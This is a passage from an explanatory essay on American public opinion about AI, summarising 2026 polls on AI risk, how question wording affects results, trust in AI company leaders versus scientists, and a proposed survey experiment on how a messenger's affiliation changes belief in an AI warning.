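METR's conclusion is compatible with Coxon's, because METR was judging models that existed in July 2026, while Coxon was talking about what the companies may build by 2030.

### What the polls ask

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

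Wording affects these figures. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Many people chose a middle answer when they could. In a Pew Research Center poll, 37 percent did so, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the general result does not seem to depend on how pollsters asked the question.

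None of this measures trust in AI researchers. People may worry about AI because they believe the researchers, dislike the companies, or fear for their jobs. Public concern also doesn't make a warning more likely to be true. It is mainly useful to researchers as a guide to what their audience already believes. In the worked example, a listener who began at 50 percent instead of 20 would end at 80 percent after hearing the same warning from the neutral expert.

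Polls about trust mostly ask about the people in charge. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI. By contrast, Pew found in 2024 that 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest. A safety researcher at Anthropic is both a scientist and one of AI's makers, and pollsters have rarely, if ever, asked about people in that position separately. The public may see such a researcher mainly as a scientist or mainly as a company employee.

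A pollster could measure how much a resignation or a university post adds to an AI researcher's credibility with the public. The pollster would show several large random groups the same warning about AI, but tell each group that it came from a different person, such as a chief executive, a current employee, a former employee who gave up shares, or a university scientist with no ties to the industry. The pollster would then compare how many people in each group believed the warning.
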